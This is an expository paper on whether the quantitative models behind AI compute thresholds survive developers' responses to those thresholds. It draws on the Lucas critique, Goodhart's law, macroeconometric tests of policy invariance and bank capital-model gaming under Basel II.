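# Policy-invariance problems in the quantitative models behind AI governance thresholds

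## Thresholds, the models behind them, and what policy invariance means

A relation between two quantities is policy-invariant if it stays the same when the policy changes. The idea comes from economics, where it bears on whether a government can use past data to predict the effect of a new rule. It matters for AI governance because regulators and AI companies now set thresholds. A threshold is a value of some measure, such as an amount of computation, a test score or an estimated level of risk, above which legal or company obligations begin. Analysts choose and defend thresholds with quantitative models, which they mostly fit to data from before the threshold existed.

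Suppose a regulator finds that a dangerous ability, such as giving competent help with a cyberattack, appears in AI systems on the market that were trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and hardly ever in those trained with fewer. The regulator sets a threshold at 10^25 and requires safety tests above it. Developers now have an incentive to avoid the tests by reaching the same ability with fewer operations, which they did not have when the regulator collected its data. If they succeed, the threshold will have made the finding that justified it false. Whether they can, and how an outsider would notice, are empirical questions.

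The word "model" has two uses in this field. An AI model is the trained system. A quantitative model is a set of equations that an analyst uses to predict something about AI models or the companies that build them.

### Training compute and scaling laws

A developer trains an AI model by running a large body of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled.

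In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) use the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so a developer would need some 53,000 of them to reach 10^25 FLOP in that time. They estimate that the computing for such a run costs about $7 million, and for a run of 10^26 FLOP about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and California's is ten times higher, at 10^26. At the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler report for the period since 2010, the largest training runs grew tenfold in about 20 months.

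People expect training compute to be some indication of a model's danger because of scaling laws. Researchers trained many AI models of different sizes and found that as compute, data and the number of parameters increase together, a model's prediction error (its "loss") falls along a smooth curve. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored near zero on arithmetic, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Even if they are right, the jumps still matter to regulators, who usually care whether a system can complete a task, not how close it came.

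The curve also moves as algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, improves. According to estimates in the law-journal article, these improvements are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that pace, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 10^24 in two and a half years, whether or not there is a rule.

### Four steps from a measure to a rule

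The quantitative work behind a threshold has four steps. Regulators choose a proxy, estimate how it relates to risk, set a cutoff, and predict which AI models the cutoff will cover.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the risk a rule targets. Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, favor training compute as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a cloud provider can check it without seeing inside the system. They also consider it hard to evade, because using less compute with the same algorithm produces a weaker system. A developer could more easily adjust a system's score on a particular test.

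Fitting the relation to risk is the weakest step. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Because each correlation is imperfect, Heim and Koessler describe compute as "a very crude proxy" for risk. The correlation between capability and risk depends heavily on things outside the AI model: how many people want to misuse it and how able they are, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with an attack.

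Lowering a threshold catches more dangerous systems but burdens more harmless ones. Any threshold also creates a notch, a jump in cost or obligation at that point. A developer who plans a run of 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP can avoid every duty that begins at 10^25 by cutting the run to 0.99 × 10^25. Economists who study notches look for bunching, an excess of cases just on the favorable side of the threshold.

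A regulator uses the forecast of coverage to decide how many staff to hire and to estimate how many companies the rule will burden. The forecast is nominally the last step, but developers read the rule before they decide what to train, so their decisions change both the number of AI models above the threshold and the relation between compute and risk that the regulator fitted earlier.

### Three kinds of quantitative model

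Compute-trend models extrapolate how much compute developers will use and how many AI models will exceed a threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start from the total computing power used for AI work, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 30 to 40 percent of it to training AI models for release, then divide that share between large and small training runs according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. They forecast 103 to 306 AI models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90 percent interval). A threshold at 10^25 FLOP gives developers a reason to change how they divide compute between large and small runs, which the forecast assumes will stay the same. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that regulation could make companies less keen to release AI models it covers, in which case their count would be too high.

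A capability-scaling model predicts what an AI system can do from its compute, data or training loss. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb that adds a second ingredient, inference, which is the computation a finished system performs each time it answers. Measured in orders of magnitude (OOM),

effective compute = OOM of pre-training + 0.7 × OOM of inference.

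Pre-training is the main, most expensive stage of training. By this rule, an AI model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual computation on an answer gains the equivalent of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute, and performs about as well as one trained with 10^27 FLOP. Ord warns against relying on the formula. Extra inference helps most where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and the gains from many techniques for using it plateau.

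Risk models use capabilities, safeguards and attempts at misuse to estimate the probability or size of harm. Suppose 50 groups a year try to use an AI model for a serious cyberattack, its safeguards stop 90% of them, 20% of the rest succeed, and each success costs $100 million. Expected harm is then 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 × $100 million, or $100 million a year. If a rule requires the developer to halve the share of groups that get past the safeguards, an analyst who changes only that factor will predict that harm also halves. But some of the 50 groups may give up when they hear of the new safeguards, and others may move to a competitor's system, which the calculation does not cover.

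### Fitted relations and the choices behind them

All three examples contain at least one relation that holds only while people keep making the same choices. Economists have terms for this, and *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives an everyday example. Couples usually buy wedding rings some weeks before they marry, so ring sales in April predict weddings in June, and perhaps births a year or so later. If a government that wanted fewer births restricted ring sales, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the correlation would collapse.

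The equation that predicts weddings from ring sales is a reduced-form model, meaning a fitted statistical relation that does not represent the choices that produced the data. It works well for a caterer predicting how busy June will be. A structural model represents the choices, constraints and technology behind the data, so an analyst can change a rule inside it. A structural model of weddings would include the number of couples who want to marry, what the ceremony requires and what a ring costs. An analyst could remove rings from it and see that the weddings still happen. The wish to marry is policy-invariant with respect to a restriction on rings, but it might not be with respect to a heavy tax on married couples, so anyone who claims that something is invariant needs to specify for which policies.

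Ord's formula allows the same exercise for a compute threshold. Write T for the orders of magnitude of training compute, I for the orders of magnitude of inference above the customary level, and C for capability, so that C = T + 0.7 × I. While every developer uses the customary amount of inference, I is zero and C = T. Suppose a regulator correctly finds that a dangerous ability appears at T = 25 under these conditions and sets the threshold there. A developer can then train at T = 24 and reach the same capability by raising I to 1/0.7, or about 1.4, which means about 27 times the customary computation per answer. (Studies that Ord cites put the coefficient between 0.5 and 1, which gives a range of 10 to 100 times.) The relation C = T fails even though the technology hasn't changed, because it depended on developers using the customary amount of inference and the threshold gave them a reason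 to use more.

Heim and Koessler's view that developers cannot easily evade a compute threshold therefore holds only if the amount of inference is fixed, a condition they did not stress in 2024. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing training-compute regimes and finds none that attaches an obligation to inference.

### The Lucas critique, Goodhart's law, gaming and drift

A behavioral response is any change, intended or not, in what developers do because a threshold exists. Writers on AI thresholds often do not distinguish such responses from other reasons a threshold might stop working.

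The Lucas critique is that an equation fitted under one policy need not hold under another, because people's decisions depend on the policy they expect to face. The American economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. The equation can fail even if nobody cheats or knows that the analyst exists. Lucas objected to using the economic models of the day to compare untried policies, but he did not dispute that they forecast well over short periods.

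Goodhart's law is popularly stated as the claim that a measure stops measuring well once someone uses it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart's original version, written in 1975 about monetary policy, was that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This is closer to Lucas's argument than the popular form is. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, reads Goodhart as describing a breakdown of inference when rules change, and traces the concern with people who exploit a measure to the social scientist Donald Campbell. Steele finds Goodhart more pessimistic than Lucas, because Lucas allowed that an analyst can build people's likely reactions into the model.

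Goodhart's law also covers failures that involve no opponent. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. First, selecting for high values of an imperfect proxy also selects for cases where the proxy reads too high, so a list of AI models above 10^25 FLOP will include a few whose developers trained wastefully. Second, a relation that holds in the ordinary range may fail at extreme values. Third, the regulator's intervention can disturb the link between measure and goal, as when a planner builds so many windmills that they slow the wind the plan relied on. Only the fourth mechanism, which they call adversarial, requires another party with different aims.

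Threshold gaming belongs under that adversarial heading because it is a behavioral response that lowers the measured quantity without lowering the risk the rule targets. A developer games the threshold by training at 10^24 FLOP and recovering the dangerous ability through inference, but not by training a smaller AI model and accepting that it is less capable. Both responses would show up as bunching below the threshold.

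Technical drift is a change in the relation between proxy and risk that would have happened without any rule. Lucas grants in a footnote that some shifts in fitted parameters come from technological change rather than from people adapting to policy. Heim and Koessler likewise class gains in algorithmic efficiency as natural progress rather than circumvention. It is hard to tell whether a given technique reflects drift or gaming. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, in which a developer trains a small AI model on the outputs of a larger one, as one way to get comparable capability below a threshold. But developers also distill to save money, and would do so if no threshold existed. A small, capable system can therefore result from either drift or gaming, and its specifications will not show which. Distinguishing them requires a comparison, for instance with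 developers whom the rule does not cover.

Drift and gaming need different remedies. A regulator who faces drift can measure the new relation every year or two and move the threshold. If developers are gaming the threshold, they will respond to the new one as well, so the regulator needs a different proxy or a model that includes their response.

A fitted relation can also break because the rule works. For example, AI models above a compute threshold might cause ten times as many serious incidents as those below it. If the law then requires tests and safeguards above the threshold and developers comply, the incident rate there could fall to the rate below. An analyst who fits the new data would find that compute no longer predicts incidents, and might recommend abolishing the threshold that caused the improvement. Conversely, if developers file the paperwork but change nothing else, the old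 relation survives even though the rule has achieved nothing. Gaming would also narrow the gap between large and small AI models, but by raising incidents below the threshold rather than reducing them above it.

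## The original case: inflation, unemployment and the Lucas critique

In the 1960s American economists built models of the national economy, the largest with hundreds of equations. Each equation described one kind of behavior, such as how much households spend, how much firms invest or how fast wages rise, and the economists estimated its coefficients mostly from data since the Second World War. They used the models to forecast the next few quarters. To compare policies, they entered different paths for taxes or the money supply, ran the model and read off the effects on output and unemployment.

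The wage and price equations contained a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, called the Phillips curve after A. W. Phillips, who had found a similar pattern in British data for 1861 to 1957. The models implied that, in the long run, a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that it could not, because workers and firms would come to expect the higher inflation and build it into wages and prices. Economists tested this argument by simulating the large models, and the results uniformly contradicted it. Lucas replied that these tests were irrelevant because the simulations did not let people revise their expectations when policy changed, which was the mechanism in dispute.

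He wrote the standard method as

y(next period) = F(y, x, θ, ε),

where y is the state of the economy, x the policy variables, ε a set of random shocks, and θ the coefficients that economists estimate from past data. To evaluate a policy, they changed x and left θ alone. But θ summarizes decisions about saving, investing and pricing, and people make those decisions with some view of what x will do in the future. If λ describes the policy rule, the coefficients are really θ(λ), and a change in the rule moves both x and θ.

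Lucas thought that forecasters already behaved as if the parameters θ drifted. They rarely used the available data for 1929 to 1946, although more data should have sharpened their estimates. They refitted the wage and price equations often, and when recent forecasts had been too high, they lowered the intercept by the average error. These habits work well for predicting the next quarter. But if θ drifts at random, the uncertainty of a long-run simulation grows without limit, so a good short-run forecasting record is no evidence that a model can compare policies.

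The underlying idea was older than the models. In 1938 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch called a relation autonomous if it would still hold when other relations changed. Trygve Haavelmo gave an example in 1944. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can find an accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed, and can use it to drive at a chosen speed. The relation doesn't explain how the engine works, and it may fail as soon as any part of the car changes. Jacob Marschak added in 1953 that an analyst needs to know the structure behind a relation only if the policy being considered alters that structure. Lucas credited Marschak and the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen with having anticipated most of his criticisms. He added a specific account of how the coefficients change, taken from John Muth's theory of rational expectations. In that theory people's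 forecasts match the true probabilities, including those that follow from the government's policy rule.

### Consumption and investment

Lucas's first example was household spending. In Friedman's theory, people spend a fixed share of their permanent income, which is roughly what they expect to earn per year over the long run. They estimate it from past incomes, giving recent years more weight, so an economist who regresses spending on present and past income will get a good fit.

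Suppose the government announces a permanent payment of $1,000 a year, and households spend 90 percent of permanent income. Households that believe the announcement raise their spending by $900 at once. The fitted equation treats the payment like any other rise in income, and many past rises were temporary. If households discount the future by 5 percent a year and the weight on past income is multiplied by 0.6 for each year further back, Lucas's formulas show that the equation predicts an increase of $387 in the first year and $592 in the second, approaching $900 only gradually. For a payment that grows every year, the ratio of predicted to actual effect never converges to one. Lucas called such forecasts "correctibly incorrect" because an economist who knew of the announcement and the theory could have made a better one.

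The second example was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated its effect on the assumption that firms expect every tax change to be permanent. Governments, however, use such credits to fight recessions, and want firms to see them as temporary so that they bring purchases forward. Lucas considered a credit that comes often but never lasts. Firms wait while it is off and buy while it is on, so switching it on raises the capital stock they want by a factor of

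(2 + r − d) / (r + d)

more than a permanent credit would, where r is the yearly cost of capital and d the rate at which equipment wears out. With r = 0.14 and d = 0.15 the factor is about 7. For a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one, it is about 4.5. An economist with perfect estimates of every other coefficient would still have been wrong by that much.

### The Phillips curve

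The third example is the one that made the critique famous, and a simplified version takes four lines. Write u for unemployment, π for this year's inflation, π₋₁ for last year's and πᵉ for the inflation people expected. Unemployment departs from its normal level u* only when inflation surprises people:

u = u* − a(π − πᵉ)

The central bank's policy produces inflation according to a rule with two numbers, m and r, plus an unpredictable error e:

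π = m + rπ₋₁ + e

People who know the rule expect

πᵉ = m + rπ₋₁

and putting this into the first equation gives

u = (u* + am) − aπ + arπ₋₁.

An economist who regresses unemployment on this year's and last year's inflation will find these coefficients. The fit will stay good as long as the central bank keeps to its rule. But the constant contains m and the coefficient on last year's inflation contains r, and the central bank chooses both.

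Let a = 0.5, r = 0.5 and m = 1. Inflation then settles at m/(1 − r), or 2 percent, and the fitted equation is u = u* + 0.5 − 0.5π + 0.25π₋₁. The central bank treats this equation as a stable trade-off and raises m to 3, which takes steady inflation to 6 percent. With both inflation terms at 6, the old equation gives u* + 0.5 − 3 + 1.5, which puts unemployment one point below u*. But unemployment stays at u*, because people expect the 6 percent inflation. A new regression would have a constant of u* + 1.5 instead of u* + 0.5.

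The old equation would have forecast correctly if the bank had raised m secretly, but it is useless for forecasting a policy that everybody understands. With the rise kept secret, people would have gone on expecting 1 + 0.5π₋₁ while the bank delivered 3 + 0.5π₋₁. Inflation would then have exceeded expectations by two points every year, and unemployment would have been one point below normal, until people noticed.

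In Lucas's version, even the slope a depends on policy. Sellers work in many separate markets, and each sees the price of its own product before it learns the general price level. When its price rises, a seller must guess whether demand for its product has grown or all prices are rising, and it produces more only to the extent that it believes demand has grown. The slope is proportional to τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of surprises in the general price level. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. If erratic monetary policy then triples σ², the fraction falls to one quarter, and a given surprise in inflation has half its former effect on output.

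Lucas rejected the defense that coefficients change slowly enough for forecasts to be safe for a few quarters. A temporary income tax surcharge, for example, immediately makes people spend a larger share of their after-tax income. He thought economists could predict the effects of a stable rule that the public understands by estimating how the behavioral parameters, θ, depend on the policy parameters, λ. He thought no conceivable model could predict the effects of improvised or secret policies. He concluded that governments that want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence."

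### Looking for the effect in data

Economists who worked with the large models answered that the size of the effect had to be measured. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, describes how Keynesians in the 1970s and 1980s used econometric studies to argue that the critique mattered little in practice. Others tried to repair the models. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* set out a way to simulate two existing models as if people formed their expectations rationally. One of the two was built jointly by the Federal Reserve, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania.

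Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard made a direct test possible in *Exogeneity* (1983). They divided a statistical model into two parts. One part gives, for example, unemployment for any value of inflation. The other describes how inflation comes about, including the policy rule. Inflation is weakly exogenous if an analyst can estimate the coefficients in the unemployment equation without modeling the inflation process and lose no information about them. It is super-exogenous if it is weakly exogenous and those coefficients stay the same when the inflation process changes. Super-exogeneity is a statistical definition of policy invariance for a particular relation and a particular range of policy changes. To test for it, an analyst establishes that the policy process changed at some date and then checks whether the fitted relation changed with it. In the example above, the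 constant moves by one point when m goes from 1 to 3, so inflation is not super-exogenous.

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, reviewed every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence in them to support the critique. Their own test on British money demand (the amount of money people choose to hold) contradicted it, as did numerous tests by others on other economic relationships. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a statistical review of the literature, found that the apparent support disappeared once it discounted models with questionable specifications.

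Finding no shift proves little if the test would have missed one. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) applied the super-exogeneity test to a theoretical economy in which the critique holds and matters quantitatively. The test could not detect the effect in samples of realistic size.

A rough calculation with the Phillips curve example shows why. Suppose influences other than inflation move unemployment with a standard deviation of 2 points, and an economist has 20 years of data before the change in m and 20 after. Even if the economist knows the slopes exactly, the estimated shift in the constant has a standard error of 2 × √(2/20), about 0.63. The true shift of one point is only 1.6 standard errors, so a test at the usual 5 percent level would miss it about two times in three, even though the policy mistake would be as large as before.

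In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, a 2002 working paper that became a journal article in 2005, Rudebusch judged Lindé's theoretical economy a poor match for real data and ran a more realistic experiment. The economist John Taylor had estimated that the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by 0.81 percentage points for each one-point rise in inflation from 1960 to 1979, and by 1.53 points from 1987 to 1997. Lucas's argument implies that a change of that size should break models fitted to past data. Rudebusch started from the puzzle that simple models, which predict output and inflation from their own past values, nevertheless often looked stable across both periods.

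Rudebusch simulated economies in which people look ahead and know the policy rule. Each ran for 120 quarters under an early rule and 120 under a later one. He adjusted the estimated rules slightly where they would have made the economy unstable. He then fitted a simple backward-looking model to the results and tested it for a break at the date the rule changed. A test at the 5 percent level finds a break 5 percent of the time when there is none. Across the cases where the critique applied, each with 5,000 samples, the median detection rate was 6 percent and the highest was 15.8 percent. When he roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, the highest rate was still below 50 percent.

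Low detection rates would fit Lindé's explanation, but Rudebusch also looked at the coefficients and found that they had barely changed. The sum of the coefficients on past inflation, a common measure of inflation's persistence, varied by no more than 0.18 across six policy rules. For policy changes like those the United States had made, the old equations would have been only slightly wrong.

This result is narrower than it seems, because Rudebusch left shifts in the constant terms out of the experiment. He acknowledged in a footnote that a lower inflation target would shift the constant in the inflation equation, which he called an obvious effect of the kind Lucas described. In the Phillips curve example, the whole error from raising m comes from the shift in the constant. Rudebusch's experiment therefore shows that a central bank can respond somewhat more strongly to inflation without changing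 the fitted equations much, but it gives no support for trying to exploit the trade-off by moving to higher average inflation. Rudebusch advised against using such models for rules outside historical experience.

### Modest interventions

In a 2015 interview with the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Eric Leeper described two unhelpful reactions to the Lucas critique. Some economists concluded that they could no longer analyze policy at all. Others trusted the new models built on individual choices so much that they went back to fine-tuning the economy. Leeper preferred to ask which parts of a fitted model remain reliable for a given change in policy.

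Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, gave an answer that depends on whether people come to believe that policy has changed. In their model economy, the central bank switches at random between a regime of slow money growth and one of fast growth. People cannot see which regime is in force, so they use Bayes' rule to infer it from the growth they observe. An intervention has direct effects, which an ordinary fitted model can predict, and what Leeper and Zha call expectations-formation effects, which arise when people start to believe that the regime has changed. To judge whether expectations-formation effects are likely, they divide the predicted direct effect by its normal standard deviation. They call an intervention modest if the result stays well below 2.

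They compared two ways of delivering the same total monetary stimulus over four years, in an economy whose regimes had average money growth of about 3 and 13 percent a year. Small, persistent pushes made the fitted model less accurate than large, brief ones. In the first case, each of the 48 months had a push two-thirds the size of a typical random shock. The probability that people assigned to the slow-growth regime fell from 98 percent to 4 percent, and this change in beliefs lowered output by nearly 4 percent, canceling the direct gain. In the second case, four months each had a push eight times the size of a typical shock, with none afterward. People quickly became almost certain that the regime had changed, but returned to their old belief when the pushes stopped, and after four years the effect of expectations on output was very small.

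The distance between the regimes also matters. With regimes fitted loosely to US data, in which money growth averaged 6.4 and 9.4 percent, the same small monthly intervention raised output by 4 percent and prices by 19 percent, while beliefs hardly moved. The statistic for output was above 3, which was a false positive. It can also give a false negative if people were unsure about the regime to begin with. Leeper and Zha nevertheless found that many interventions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest but still large enough to matter to policymakers.

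Economists still rely on this defense. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) concedes that its method is open to the critique, since people would notice if policy kept departing from its usual pattern in one direction. For small departures, it appeals to Leeper and Zha's argument. Like the secret increase in m, this defense works only until people learn what has changed, so a central bank that publishes a new inflation target can't use it.

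### Are structural models invariant?

Many economists responded to Lucas by building structural models whose parameters, which describe tastes and technology, were meant to be policy-invariant. Central banks mainly use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms plan ahead under uncertainty and all markets are modelled together. But Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, observed that economists had made little effort to check whether the supposedly deep parameters stay constant. According to Rudebusch, a later version of their paper rejected stability for a strongly forward-looking model, and two other studies did the same for other models of this kind. The same tests had failed to detect shifts in the older equations that these models were meant to replace.

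Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, estimated a DSGE model on 184 quarters of US data and let its parameters drift over time. Like many such models, theirs used Calvo pricing, which assumes that a fixed share of firms can reconsider their prices each quarter, whatever the state of the economy. They found that this share instead rose with inflation in the late 1960s and 1970s, and fell with it in the 1980s and 1990s. This makes sense, because a firm that leaves its price unchanged loses more when other prices are rising fast. But it also means that the parameter depends on inflation, and therefore on monetary policy.

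In *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, Cogley (2008) objected that the original paper had let only one parameter drift at a time. Whenever the pricing parameters could drift, the central bank's rule was held fixed, so a true change in the rule could appear only as a change in the pricing parameters. He and Argia Sbordone had allowed the central bank's long-run inflation target to drift, and found that constant pricing parameters then fitted US data well. Their estimates implied that a typical price lasts 4.1 months, close to the 4.4 months that other economists had found in records of individual prices.

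The two sides disagree more about Calvo pricing than about the general point. Cogley noted that Lucas had said the older models were not structural, but had never said that DSGE models were. A correctly specified model gives the same estimates of tastes and technology before and after a policy change. In a misspecified model, each estimate absorbs part of the error, so a policy change can shift all of them. Every model economists use is misspecified in some respect, so building one from individual choices makes invariance more plausible but does not guarantee it. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez cite Leonid Hurwicz, who wrote in 1962 that "the concept of structure is relative to the domain of modifications anticipated".

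### Predicting a new rule without a structural model

Structural models may not be policy-invariant, so it would help to predict the effect of a new rule from data alone. In 1995, Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed estimating the effect of a surprise change in the interest rate, then adding a new surprise every quarter so that the rate follows the path the new rule would have produced. This method is open to the Lucas critique because people who knew about the new rule would not be surprised every quarter.

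McKay and Wolf (2023) proved in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* that a different combination of shocks avoids the problem under two conditions. The economy must be approximately linear, and policy must affect people only through the present and expected future path of the policy instrument, here the interest rate. People then respond the same way to an expected low rate whether it comes from a new rule or from announced exceptions to the old one. An economist who has measured the effects of immediate surprises and of news about future changes can combine these shocks, all at the starting date, so that people expect the same path of rates as under the new rule.

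*Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression* (Fujiwara and Pagan, 2024) gives a small example. A central bank raises its interest rate by 1.1 points for every point of inflation. A cost shock, such as a rise in oil prices, then lasts two periods, and an economist wants to know what would have happened if the bank had held its rate fixed. The first three rows of the table give the effects under the existing rule, in percentage points.

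| Event | Inflation now | Inflation next period | Rate now | Rate next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost shock | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Surprise rate rise of 1 point now | −0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| News of a 1-point rise next period | −0.22 | −0.48 | −0.25 | 0.48 |
| Cost shock, minus 2.19 × surprise, minus 1.1 × news | 1.99 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The economist finds the combination that leaves the interest rate unchanged in both periods, shown in the last row. Inflation rises by 1.99 points and then by 1 point, exactly as in the full model when the bank fixes its rate. The economist calculated this using only the measured effects, without the equations behind them.

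Real cases need many more policy shocks. An economist would need 40 distinct ones to reproduce any possible path of interest rates over 40 quarters. McKay and Wolf had good evidence on only two, so they chose the mixture of those two that came closest to the new rule. They applied this method to five alternative policies and got a close match for all except a fixed interest rate.

Fujiwara and Pagan accept the theorem but doubt that anyone can apply it. In their example, an economist who observes only inflation and the interest rate cannot recover three shocks from those two series without knowing the model. Data from outside the model would help only under assumptions they find questionable. They also object that monetary policy may work through channels other than the interest rate, in which case the method gives wrong answers even when the economist has measured every shock correctly.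 *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) holds the policy instrument to a chosen path, and builds on McKay and Wolf's result to relate this method to a change of rule. It calls the equivalence between the two "a scope condition rather than a resolution of the Lucas critique", because it depends on restrictions such as McKay and Wolf's assumption that policy affects people only through the expected path of the instrument.

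McKay and Wolf acknowledge that their conditions fail in some cases. They say their method is less suited to studying a new inflation target, and they exclude economies like the one in Lucas's earlier work, where people try to infer what the government is doing from what they observe. The move from 2 to 6 percent inflation is a change of target, and Lucas's account of sellers who cannot tell a general price rise from a rise in their own market is close to the excluded case. The method is best suited to comparing responses to a temporary shock when the long-run average does not change.

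Two lessons carry over to AI thresholds. Regulators cannot assume that a published rule will go unnoticed, and a fitted relation that has held over a short record may still fail when the rule changes.

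## Bank risk models after regulators made capital depend on them

Since the late 1990s, large banks have used their own risk models to calculate how much capital the law requires them to hold. By contrast, no household's or firm's legal obligations depended on the predictions of the macroeconomic models that central banks used to choose policies. Economists have compared the banks' estimates with later losses, which makes banking the closest measured precedent for rules that rely on an AI company's own assessment of risk.

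A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders rather than from depositors and other lenders. If a bank has lent $100 million and $8 million of that was capital, it can lose $8 million before its depositors and other lenders lose anything. Shareholders often prefer to put in less, because deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue let a bank borrow cheaply even when it takes large risks. Regulators therefore set a minimum level of capital. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the major economies, agrees on international standards, which each country writes into its own law.

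### How a lower estimate reduces required capital

The first Basel standard, in 1988, sorted assets into a few classes with fixed risk weights. Loans to companies had a weight of 100 percent and banks needed capital equal to 8 percent of the weighted amount, so a loan of €100 million required €8 million of capital whichever company borrowed it. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks with approved models calculate the weight instead. The bank estimated the probability that a borrower would default within a year, and a formula in the standard converted this into a risk weight. Required capital was still 8 percent of the weighted amount (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*).

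The median estimated default probability in the German data was 0.38 percent. That gives a risk weight of 65 percent, so an unsecured loan of €100 million requires €5.2 million of capital. If the bank estimated the probability at 0.54 percent instead, it would need €6.1 million. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so lowering an estimate by a tenth of a percentage point saves more capital when the estimate is already low.

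Since 1996, the Basel Committee had allowed banks to use internal models to calculate capital for trading losses. These models estimate value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability. A one-day VaR of $10 million at the 99 percent level means that the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in 100. The rule required capital of at least three times the ten-day VaR. Most banks calculated the ten-day figure by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten, so this bank would need about $95 million of capital. If its model put the one-day VaR at $8 million instead, it would need about $76 million.

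The shortcut is valid only if daily returns are normally distributed, independent of one another and equally volatile at all times, and none of these conditions holds. *The Emperor has no Clothes* (Daníelsson, 2001) suggests that the true ten-day figure could plausibly be half or twice what the shortcut gives.

### Daníelsson's corollary

Jón Daníelsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, proposed a corollary to Goodhart's law: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." He described two ways this could happen. Banks can adjust their models or portfolios to lower their measured risk. When many banks act on similar models, they also change the risk that the models are supposed to measure.

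Daníelsson used an example from the mathematician Marco Avellaneda to show how a portfolio can carry risk that VaR does not capture. A bank can choose among 100 bonds that cost $100 each. Each bond pays $2 with a probability of 99 percent and otherwise loses its whole value, independently of the others. If the bank buys one of each, its 95 percent VaR is $106, the loss if three of them default. If it puts the full $10,000 into a single bond, it has a 99 percent chance of earning $200 and a 1 percent chance of losing everything, yet its 95 percent VaR shows no loss. A bank can use options to get a similar result at whatever level the regulator chooses, by insuring itself against losses close to that level and taking on larger losses beyond it. Daníelsson pointed out that such a strategy is legal, lowers the bank's expected profit and makes its worst outcomes worse.

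The other mechanism requires no manipulation. Most risk models assume that their forecasts don't affect market prices. But a bank that sees higher risk sells, and its sales move prices. Economists call risk that arises from market participants' own reactions endogenous. During the Russian crisis of 1998, the volatility of some assets rose from 16 to 40. VaR is roughly proportional to volatility, so a bank already at its VaR limit would have had to sell 60 percent of its holdings of those assets to get back under it. Many banks had similar models and limits, so they sold the same assets at the same time. Prices fell further, which raised measured volatility again. A model fitted to the calm years before 1998 had no data on this feedback between sales and volatility.

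Daníelsson also cited the 1987 stock market crash, when many investors followed the same automatic selling strategy. He acknowledged that regulation played no direct role then, and that banks would reduce their holdings after a shock even without a rule. The two crises are therefore good evidence that shared models can amplify a fall in prices, but they don't show how much the Basel rules added to the fall.

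Poor forecasts do not prove that banks manipulated anything. In one set of tests of standard VaR models on stock, bond, oil and currency prices from the 1990s, losses exceeded the 99 percent VaR anywhere from about 0.4 to more than 2 times as often as they should have, depending on the asset and the method, even though no bank had a stake in the results. To find the effect of regulation, one needs to compare estimates that count toward capital with similar estimates that do not.

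### Loans in Germany

When Germany introduced Basel II, 45 of the 1,603 banks that Behn and colleagues studied adopted the model-based approach. They could not move all their loans to it at once, because supervisors had to approve the model for each portfolio, and this took several years. In the meantime, the same bank estimated default probabilities for loans where the estimate determined the bank's capital requirement and for loans where it did not.

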